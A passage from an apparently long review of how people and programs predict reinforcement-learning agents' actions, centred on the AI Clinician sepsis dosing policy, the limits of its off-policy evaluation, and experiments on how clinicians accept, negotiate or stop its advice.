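| 10 and 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Every group scored 25% or less |

In Decision 4, people who saw reward bars predicted the agent's move more often than people who didn't, but still less often than chance. The agent attacked enemy tanks only when there was no other enemy, probably because none of its six kinds of reward covered tanks. Most people expected it to attack the tank, often because the tank was threatening a friendly city. Only 19 people predicted the move correctly, and about 13 of them had seen reward bars. That is roughly 21% of the people with bars and 10% of those without, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four quadrants.

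Anderson and colleagues think people with both explanations did worst at decisions 6, 9 and 11 because they had too much to take in. At every decision, seeing both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. The same was true of the time pressure people reported. This group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together, although people had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. However, the group saw four rows of saliency maps where the saliency group saw one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of combining explanations from the effect of showing more. People who saw reward bars, with or without the maps, reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007).

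The answers at decision 6 suggest another reason, which is that someone with a worse general theory of the agent can still make a better prediction about a particular move. One person without explanations correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health. Another, who had both explanations, predicted wrongly, partly on the grounds that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). The second answer is the better general account of the agent. Under the researchers' marking scheme, participants gained points for noticing that the agent preferred healthy targets and lost points for saying that it picked weak ones.

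Some people also tried to predict the explanation first and then the move, for example by guessing which target would have the tallest bar. People with reward bars did this about three times as often as those with only saliency maps. The group that saw only the bars also referred to the map of the current situation less than any other group. This may have hurt their predictions, since the explanations described past situations.

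### What a prediction test can show

Prediction tests still have a clear advantage over asking people whether they are satisfied with an explanation or trust the agent, because researchers can check each prediction against the agent's next move. Ratings record only impressions, and people can feel that they understand an explanation even when they have learned nothing from it.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found such a gap between impression and performance. They trained agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then saw explanations of single decisions and tried to identify the agent's goal. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

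| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description in words almost as well as the video, but their predictions from it were close to chance. Even their "very confident" answers based on the description were right only 20.8% of the time. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating, although it led to the second most accurate predictions.

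Ratings sometimes agree with performance. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people who received explanations of how several agents depended on each other correctly answered more questions about which tasks would happen, and they also rated those explanations higher than a simpler kind. The ratings alone could not have shown that the explanations helped people predict what the agents would do.

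Towers and colleagues asked about goals because they consider the next action too narrow a target. Someone may predict a left turn without knowing which later rewards it is meant to earn. *CausalXRL* (2026) falls between these two approaches, asking people what will happen a few steps later in a strategy game. Some questions about goals are also easy. The reward forecast did well mainly on the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone.

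Easy moves cause the same problem in the tank game. At decision 5 there was only one enemy on the map, and almost everyone predicted the attack. Someone who gets the four easy decisions right and guesses the other ten will score, on average, 4 + 10 × 0.25 = 6.5 out of 14, or 46%. That is much better than the 25% expected by chance, but it doesn't show any understanding of how this agent differs from any other sensible player. A fair test needs moves where a simple rule and an understanding of the agent lead to different answers.

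It also matters what people are predicting. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a decision tree to imitate an agent that plays *Ms. Pac-Man*. A neural network reduces the screen to 16 numbers, called features, and the tree then chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Fifty people received the tree and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose in each. Afterwards they rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (would rely on them fully).

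The 50 people were therefore predicting the tree's output rather than the agent's next move. Someone can answer correctly by following the branches without knowing what feature 13 represents, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. The printed questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree's first branch depends on feature 13, so it is unclear how anyone could have followed it from the top.

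How much a person learns about the agent from such a tree depends on how closely the tree imitates it. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the full tree scored almost exactly the same as the agent. But for one agent in a spacecraft-landing game, a tree earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. It chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states, so a person who read it perfectly would still mispredict the agent in the other 22%. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves people's comprehension and trust. However, the trust ratings cover only one tree, with no other explanation for comparison, and do not show whether relying on that tree would have been wise.

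Someone who predicts an agent's moves perfectly may still not know whether those moves are good. They could foresee that the tank agent will ignore an enemy tank without knowing whether it should. Anderson and colleagues asked when the agent was likely to make a bad choice, which is closer to what a supervisor needs to know, but their analysis focuses on the predictions and descriptions. Nobody in these experiments could overrule the agent, whereas clinicians can use or ignore an explanation when they choose a dose.

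### Forecasting an agent's moves by computer

If people find it hard to turn explanations into predictions, a second program could make the predictions for them. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried this in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* with four agents that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning ahead helps because a box can get permanently stuck.

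Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly. Before each move they try out sequences of actions in a world model, a learned program that predicts how the game will respond. A third agent, DRC, has no world model but behaves in some ways as if it planned. For example, it plays better when given more time to compute. The fourth, IMPALA, does not plan.

For each agent, the researchers trained neural networks on up to 50,000 recorded moves to predict the agent's next five actions and whether it would step on a particular blue square within five moves. A prediction of the next five actions counted as correct only if all five were right. The blue square had no effect on the game, and stood in for an event an observer might want to know about in advance.

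The networks always received the current state and action. In some tests they also received the agent's inner state. For MuZero, this was the sequence of moves it had explored most often, and for DRC and IMPALA, it was the activity of their neural networks. In other tests, the researchers ran a copy of the agent in a world model for five steps and gave the networks the result.

Where agents had plans, reading them worked very well for predicting actions. MuZero's plans raised the share of forecasts that got all five actions right from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's plans brought a similar gain. If errors at each step were independent, this would mean an increase from about 83% to 97% per action. The forecasts weren't perfect, partly because MuZero makes a new plan at every move, which can differ from the previous one. The neural activity of DRC and IMPALA improved action forecasts moderately but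 did not help forecast visits to the blue square. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignored the square because it earned no reward.

Simulation worked much better for DRC and IMPALA. Its forecasts were more accurate than those made from MuZero's and Thinker's plans, because the world model was so close to the real game that the simulated agent acted almost exactly as the real one would. The researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, which would have required a model that stayed accurate for twice as many steps, so the results don't show which method is best for those two agents.

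A hospital or a road is much harder to model than Sokoban, so Chung and colleagues made the world model worse in three ways. They shrank it, made the game randomly cancel a quarter of the agent's actions, and showed the player in slightly the wrong place. Forecasts of actions generally degraded less when they came from plans than from simulation. A plan can still be useful when the model gets details of the scene wrong, whereas a simulated agent may behave oddly if it meets scenes unlike any in its training. For forecasts about the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

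A warning system would need forecasts of events more than of actions. In the experiment, the blue square disappeared from pictures produced by the smaller world model. A system whose model leaves out a pedestrian or a kidney problem cannot warn about it, however well it forecasts the agent's steering or dosing. The designers would have to decide in advance which events matter, make sure the model represents them, and collect enough labelled examples, which may be hard to find because dangerous events are rare. Plan-based forecasts also require access to the agent's inner computations, and the designers would need to check the predictor, and perhaps retrain it, whenever the agent changed.

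When dangerous actions are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct ones. Suppose an agent is about to do something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 five-step periods, and the predictor raises an alarm in 90% of those periods and 1% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 periods, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 12 is correct. Chung and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead people to shut down an agent without good reason. People might also learn to ignore the alarms, including the correct ones.

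The warning must also come early enough to act on. If a driving agent chose an action ten times a second, a five-step forecast would give the driver half a second's notice. The person warned must be able to do better than the agent, and the students in the landing game mostly could not.

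## The AI Clinician: how a sepsis dosing policy is learned and checked

Doctors, unlike most of the players in these experiments, can overrule an agent, but it is often hard to tell whether they were right to. One well-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) and claimed that the treatments it selected were, on average, reliably better than the doctors' own. They based this claim entirely on old hospital records, so it depends on how well one can infer from such records what a different treatment would have done.

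### Why the right dose is unknown

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors can raise it with intravenous fluid, which increases blood volume, or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the tissues and harms the organs, and too much vasopressor can raise the pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

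Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the traditional approach, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight (2.4 litres for someone who weighs 80 kg), and add vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. But Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, report that recent randomised trials found no difference in deaths between patients given more fluid after the first treatment and those given less. In another trial, doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and these patients needed organ support for less time.

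Fluid may therefore help some patients and harm others, which is a good reason to want a policy that adapts to each patient. It also means that nobody has a set of correct doses to check the agent's advice against.

### From hospital records to a policy

Komorowski and colleagues built the agent in five steps:

1. They took the records of 17,083 sepsis admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. For each one they extracted 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, over up to 72 hours, and summarised them in four-hour blocks.
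2. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is a state, and there are two more states for discharge and death.
3. They divided the doses of each drug into five levels, one for no drug and four that each cover a quarter of the doses doctors had given. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible actions.
4. In 80% of the records, they counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
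5. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with nothing in between. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a death 14 blocks later still counts as −87.

The counts form a simple model of how patients change under treatment. The researchers found the best policy for this model by policy iteration. This method starts with a random policy, then alternates between calculating the value of every state under the current policy and switching each state to the action with the highest Q-value.

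For example, suppose dose A leads to a state worth 80 points in 60% of cases and to one worth 10 points in the other 40%, while dose B leads to each half the time:

Q(A) = 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10) = 51.5

Q(B) = 0.99 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10) = 44.6

The policy switches to dose A. This makes the current state more valuable, which may change the best dose in the states that lead to it, so the calculations repeat until the policy's dose no longer changes in any state.

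On average, the policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give. The researchers applied it to a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals. Patients there had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have recommended them 30% of the time. A doctor using it would often see it recommend a vasopressor she was not planning to give.

### Where surprising advice comes from

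Some surprising advice comes from states that group different patients together. Suppose a state contains 80 patients with healthy hearts and 20 with heart failure. Extra fluid raises survival from 80% to 90% in the first group but lowers it from 70% to 50% in the second. Of all 100 patients, 82 survive with the fluid and 78 without it, so the agent recommends it for everyone, including the 20 with heart failure. A doctor who knows that a patient has heart failure would be right to overrule the recommendation.

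The agent's recommendations also depend on how the researchers define the states. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a sepsis agent on similar records with 100 states. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the first in only 26% of cases. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that a different kind of sepsis agent was also sensitive to such choices, including the length of the time blocks and the random seed. A recommendation that surprises a doctor might therefore not be repeated by a retrained version of the same agent.

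The states also leave out most of the patient's history. Habli and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician ignores earlier states when it chooses a dose, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressors that go against usual practice.

Doses that doctors rarely gave also cause surprises. The training records contain roughly 197,000 blocks, spread over 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and dose. That averages about ten blocks per combination, and many have far fewer because doctors favour certain doses. Leaving out the rarest transitions helps, but a dose given to only five patients can still look good by luck.

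Gottesman and colleagues found that their agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the agents favoured an alternative that doctors had hardly ever tried.

Doctors also act on observations that are not recorded. Suppose a state contains 40 patients who look very ill to their doctor and 60 who look better, although their recorded measurements are the same. The doctor gives the first group a high dose, and 50% survive. She gives the second group a low dose, and 80% survive. Based on these survival rates, the agent recommends the low dose for everyone, even if only 40% of the very ill patients would survive on it. Statisticians call this confounding, and more records of the same kind would not remove it.

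Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid losses that no device records. The agent may recommend more fluid for a patient when a clinician can see that he already has too much. A doctor could anticipate this kind of error because she has information that the agent lacks.

### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

Trying out an untested dosing policy on patients could kill some of them, so researchers first use off-policy evaluation. This estimates how a new policy would have done from the records of patients treated under another policy, here the doctors' own. Komorowski and colleagues used a method called weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have done:

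weight = product over all blocks of (agent's probability of the recorded dose / doctors' probability of that dose)

estimated value = sum of (weight × reward) / sum of weights

If the agent always chose its recommended dose, any patient who received even one different dose would have a weight of zero. The researchers therefore assumed that the agent chooses its recommended dose 99% of the time and another dose 1% of the time.

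In an invented example, 100 patients have two blocks each. Doctors give a low dose 80% of the time and a high dose 20%, while the agent always recommends the high dose. A high-dose block multiplies the weight by 0.99 / 0.2 = 4.95, and a low-dose block multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125.

| Doses the doctors gave | Patients | Weight of each | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 4 | 24.5 | 98% |
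| One high, one low | 32 | 0.062 | 2% |
| Low, low | 64 | 0.00016 | 0.01% |

If three quarters of the patients in every row survive, the estimate for the agent is 50 points, the same as the doctors' average. If the one patient who died in the first row had lived, the estimate for the agent would rise to 99, but the doctors' average only to 52.

The problem is worse in real records, because histories in the Boston data average about 14 blocks. If doctors agreed with the agent in half the blocks, independently, only one 14-block history in 16,384 would match from start to finish, and the Boston test set had only 3,417 admissions.

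The doctors' probabilities are also estimates. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, showed that the result depends strongly on the accuracy of these estimates. Errors multiply as the weights do, so if the estimated probability is 10% too low in each of 14 blocks, the patient's weight will be more than four times its correct value.

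In the second database, the median estimate was 84.5 points for the agent and 56.9 for the doctors. A rough conversion that Gottesman and colleagues use for their own agent helps to interpret these numbers. If a share m of patients die after an average of T blocks, then:

value ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

With γ = 0.99 and stays as long as those in Boston, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The agent's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Better doses of two treatments are unlikely to save nearly everyone, especially since trials of different fluid strategies have found no difference in deaths. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that the estimate for the agent is much too high.

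There is other evidence that such estimates tend to be optimistic. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag used simulated sepsis patients, so they could run the new policy and see what happened. The policy did badly in the simulator, but weighted importance sampling and a second method, based on a learned model of the patients, both overestimated its performance.

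Gottesman and colleagues tried several evaluation methods on real records. Their agent seemed to do better than the doctors when they combined weighting with a model, but not when they used weighting alone. Three of the AI Clinician's designers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, were co-authors.

### The 2019 criticism and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published the sharpest criticism of the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered it point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

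Jeter and colleagues found that in most of their runs, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. If the method can rank giving neither drug above the doctors' treatment, its high score for the agent is hard to trust. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received neither drug, and these patients are the healthiest. They argued that a similar bias cannot explain the agent's score, because a biased agent would mostly recommend neither drug, while theirs recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

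This reply is only partly convincing. It explains the odd result for the no-drug policy, but the agent learned its doses from the model of the patients, not from the weighting method, so the doses are weak evidence about whether that method is biased. The researchers did use the weighting method to choose the final policy from 500 candidates. Choosing this way tends to favour a policy that scored well partly by chance, although they then tested the chosen policy on the second database.

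Komorowski and colleagues had also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the agent's advice. This does not show that following the advice saved lives, because patients who need little treatment may easily match the advice and survive regardless of treatment. The reply concedes that the comparison was also flawed because it averaged the difference in dose over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than advised and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

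On other points the reply is stronger. Jeter and colleagues had trained their own version of the agent on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and had shown its advice for one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that this was a different agent and that one patient proves little. They also argued that excluding patients who received only one drug or neither leaves out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start treatment at all.

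The two groups also disagreed about the agent's goal. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to respond quickly to low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues preferred to reward survival, because treatments that improve short-term measurements can make patients more likely to die later. Komorowski's group agreed that four-hour blocks are coarse, and said it had chosen them as a compromise with the available data.

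The reply describes the agent as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly and could have learned some incorrect decisions. This position is much weaker than the original claim that the agent's treatments were reliably better, and the evidence supports it more strongly.

### Checking the policy for known hazards

Off-policy evaluation tries to measure how good a policy is overall. It is easier to check whether a policy recommends things that experts already consider dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, with some of its designers on the team. They defined four hazards and counted how often doctors had chosen them in the Boston records:

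| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Doctors chose the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

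Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates how full the circulation is. The AI Clinician chose the hazardous decision significantly less often than doctors in three of the four situations. The difference was not significant in the third situation, which was by far the rarest.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the agent with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which they set by trial and error. The retrained agent recommended more low doses of vasopressor, probably because it was now penalized for leaving low blood pressure untreated. Out of 984,269 decisions, doctors made a hazardous one 21,489 times, the original agent 20,079 times and the retrained agent 18,929 times. The retrained agent made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors, about twice the original agent's reduction.

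That still leaves most of the hazards. A penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it, so the agent will still choose it if the estimated gain in survival is large enough. Merged states may also contribute, because the agent has to recommend the same dose to every patient in a state, even if some have dangerously low blood pressure and others have acceptable pressure. A separate rule that blocks the four decisions would catch these cases, but it would also block the decisions when a doctor had a good reason for them.

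Doctors sometimes have good reasons for decisions labelled hazardous. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain, who may need unusually high blood pressure, and dying patients whose doctors had decided not to treat low pressure. The researchers tried to exclude patients at the end of life but expect some remained. Doctors also tended to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The researchers did not test whether patients fared worse after the decisions they labelled hazardous, so reducing the number of such decisions may not reduce deaths.

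They estimated the value of each policy at 99.5 for the original agent, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, these values would mean that almost all of the original agent's patients survive and about half of the doctors' patients die, but in the Boston records used to build the AI Clinician, 18.9% of patients had died within 90 days. The estimates are therefore poor evidence that the penalty had little effect on performance. The hazard counts are more useful because they depend only on what each policy recommends, not on a guess about what would have happened.

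A list like this could also help doctors anticipate when the agent's advice may be dangerous. But the four hazards cover only a small part of what can go wrong. For example, Festor and colleagues note that they did not include giving large amounts of fluid quickly to patients with heart failure.

### How far dosing agents have reached patients

Reinforcement-learning agents have advised on doses for real patients, but the evidence is limited. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues tested RL-DITR, an agent that adjusts insulin doses, on 16 hospital patients. The patients' average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The study had no comparison group, so some or all of the improvement might have come from ordinary hospital care.

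Insulin dosing is also an easier problem than sepsis dosing. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a diabetes agent can be rewarded at every step for keeping glucose in range, while their sepsis agent was rewarded only at the end of the patient's history, based on whether the patient survived. Frequent glucose measurements also let doctors see within hours whether a dose worked, which should help them learn when to trust the agent.

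In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues mention an ongoing prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician, one that follows new patients instead of using old records. But in May 2026 Nguyen and colleagues still described the lack of prospective randomised trials as a major barrier to using such agents. They regard most existing results as suggestions for further research, not as a guide to treatment.

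A randomised trial would largely remove confounding, because chance would decide which doctors saw the agent's advice. It would measure the combined effect of the agent and the doctors, who may reject good advice or accept bad advice. To learn whether the doctors relied on the advice appropriately, researchers would also need to record the dose each doctor intended to give before seeing it.

### What regulators ask of the doctor

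In American law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether doctors can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if it meets several conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. If software doesn't meet the conditions, the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it as a device.

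The AI Clinician would probably have trouble meeting this condition. Its designers analysed which measurements mattered most to the policy overall, but they agree that this does not explain the advice for an individual patient. A more useful display might show how many patients in the same state had received the recommended dose, how they fared, and how much they differed from the current patient. A doctor could then see whether the advice rested on a few cases or several hundred, though she still could not see any unrecorded reasons her colleagues had for choosing those doses.

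The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the problem through human oversight. Article 14, which does not apply yet, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A dosing agent would probably count as high-risk. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine too much), and override or stop the system.

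A doctor can have the right to override an agent but lack the time or knowledge to do so well. Habli and colleagues describe a resulting dilemma in which the agent adds little if she works out her own dose first, but she has little real control over the treatment if she accepts its advice without doing so. They may underestimate the agent's value as a second opinion, since a large difference between its dose and hers could prompt her to look at the patient again.

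## How clinicians respond to sepsis dosing advice

A doctor who sees a recommended dose that differs from her own can look at the patient again, move part of the way towards the advice, or ignore it. Four experiments have tested how clinicians respond to such advice for patients with sepsis. The experiments used old patient records or a mannequin in a simulated ward, so they measured clinicians' decisions but not patient survival.

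### How far advice moves a dose

In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive-care doctors each set hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients, the first four for practice. For some patients they saw only the medical data. For others they also saw the doses that doctors in Boston had given to patients in the same state, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommendations with an explanation.

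The researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient. On average, the doses differed from those chosen without extra information by these amounts:

| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Adding the explanation had no measurable effect. An extra 90 ml an hour comes to 360 ml over one of the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks.

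Some of each shift is probably noise. The researchers counted a difference in either direction as positive, so chance differences between doctors don't cancel out. The results also don't show that doctors trust a machine more than they trust their colleagues. The other doctors' doses were real, differed in size from the AI's, and may have been closer to what the participants would have chosen anyway. Each doctor gave only one answer per patient, so nobody can calculate an individual's weight of advice.

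Doctors' doses varied more when the recommended dose was higher than usual and less when it was lower. This is probably because some doctors followed a high recommendation while others stayed near their usual dose. A low recommendation leaves less room for such differences, because a dose cannot fall below zero.

The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their state. This showed why the agent had put the patient in that state, but not why it recommended a particular dose. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and several said the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Neither a doctor's usefulness rating nor their enthusiasm for AI was significantly related to how closely they followed the advice.

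### Accepting part of a recommendation

Dose shifts do not show how a clinician arrived at the new dose. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 clinicians from one American hospital system to think aloud as they decided. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior doctors in an intensive-care unit. The researchers had retrained the AI Clinician on a newer version of the Boston database and picked moments when its advice differed from what doctors had most often done.

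Each clinician treated four patients. They had no advice for the first and a recommendation in words for the second. For the third they also saw which measurements had determined the patient's state. For the fourth they saw a chart that compared five treatments by the agent's score and by how often doctors had used them. The clinicians chose whether to start or increase each treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it alone, but did not set exact doses.

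Clinicians made the same choice as the agent on both treatments in 10 of 24 decisions (about 42%) when they saw its advice, and in 8 of 24 (33%) when they did not. The explanations made no clear difference to agreement.

On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful when it came with the list of measurements than when it came in words alone, and rated it 1.1 points higher for raising their confidence. But their direct ratings of confidence in each decision did not differ significantly. All the clinicians saw the conditions in the same order, so some of the improvement in ratings may have come from getting used to the system.

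Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the advice:

- Ignore (7 clinicians): the advice never changed their decision, although it sometimes made them doubt it.
- Negotiate (12): they accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected, changed or postponed others.
- Consider (3): they either accepted the whole recommendation or decided alone.
- Rely (2): they accepted at least part of every recommendation.

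One clinician in the "negotiate" group decided to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another agreed with the vasopressor but wanted to wait a couple of hours to see whether fluid alone would be enough. Clinicians in this group were more willing to defer to the advice when the patient seemed stable, and one called the choice "a coin toss anyway". But half of the group's 36 decisions showed no influence from the advice.

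Accepting part of a recommendation is often sensible, but it can lead to a worse treatment than either the doctor's plan or the agent's full recommendation. The agent calculates a Q-value for each combination of fluid and vasopressor, and that value doesn't apply if the doctor follows only part of the combination. Suppose a little fluid with a vasopressor is worth 80 points, a lot of fluid without one is worth 70, and a little fluid without one is worth 50. A doctor who planned to give a lot of fluid without a vasopressor, but accepts only the advice to give less fluid, ends up with the 50-point option. Partial acceptance also makes trials harder to interpret, because a record of whether the doctor followed the advice can't show that she followed half of it or carried it out two hours later.

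Another result is weak evidence that the advice pushed clinicians away from common practice without persuading them to follow the agent's recommendations. They agreed with the majority of attending physicians in 50% of decisions with advice and 63% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 36 decisions with advice that departed from the majority, only 6 fully matched the agent's recommendation. However, for two of the four patients the agent recommended exactly what the majority chose, so a decision that departed from the majority could not fully match the agent's recommendation.

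### Stopping dangerous doses

The think-aloud study could not show whether clinicians were right to reject advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* by writing the advice themselves and making some of it clearly dangerous. Thirty-eight physicians each treated six patients in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Four recommendations were safe and two were extreme over- or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to increase the vasopressor dramatically for a patient with leaky, infected heart valves and high blood pressure.

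The physicians chose doses, saw the recommendation and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (about 63) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (about 44).

The share of unsafe recommendations that physicians stopped rises to 92% if it includes cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Including them is reasonable because the colleague would probably have stopped the dose, but it makes the comparison with safe advice less fair. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. If such requests are also counted for safe advice, physicians stopped or escalated between 36% and 65% of the safe recommendations.

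Junior physicians asked for help more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), and the two groups stopped or escalated similar shares of unsafe advice. Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dangerous dose to accepting it.

A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If 1 recommendation in 50 were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about 17 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Not all of those stops would be mistakes, because "safe" means only that the dose was not dangerous, and the physician may have had a better dose in mind.

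Physicians could also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. After unsafe advice they changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 µg per kg per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Their weight of advice, the share of the distance they moved towards the recommended dose, did not differ significantly between the two. This may be because the unsafe doses were further from their own. For example, moving 20% of the way towards a dose 0.40 away is a change of 0.08, while moving 20% of the way towards one 0.05 away is a change of only 0.01. The physicians who moved furthest towards unsafe doses tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected many of these changes. Fluid doses changed less after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

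The 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more often at the explanations on it. These included a written description of the difference in Q-value between the recommended dose and the alternatives, and the training cases that had most influenced the advice. The physicians also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more often. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could probably tell from the recommended dose alone that something was wrong.

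Less extreme errors would be harder to catch, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of doses could make physicians seem better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. In the Boston records, doctors had left low blood pressure essentially untreated more than half the time, although the earlier safety check of the AI Clinician classed this as a hazard. A recommendation to do the same might not have seemed odd to them. The physicians in the simulated ward also had no time pressure and no other patients.

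### Improving on poor advice

The largest of the four experiments used subtler errors, made by a real AI system. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 American critical-care physicians for *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The system finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, groups them by which of 12 treatment plans they received over four hours, and recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. It came from *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) and is not a reinforcement-learning agent.

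With 100 patients spread over 12 plans, each plan has about eight patients, so a single death changes a typical estimate by about 12 percentage points. The system can also be confounded in the same way as the AI Clinician. When the researchers evaluated it on old records, it seemed to do better than doctors overall, but not for patients with many abnormal measurements or widely differing treatment options. So they chose six complex cases for the experiment, to see whether physicians could benefit from advice that was often poor.

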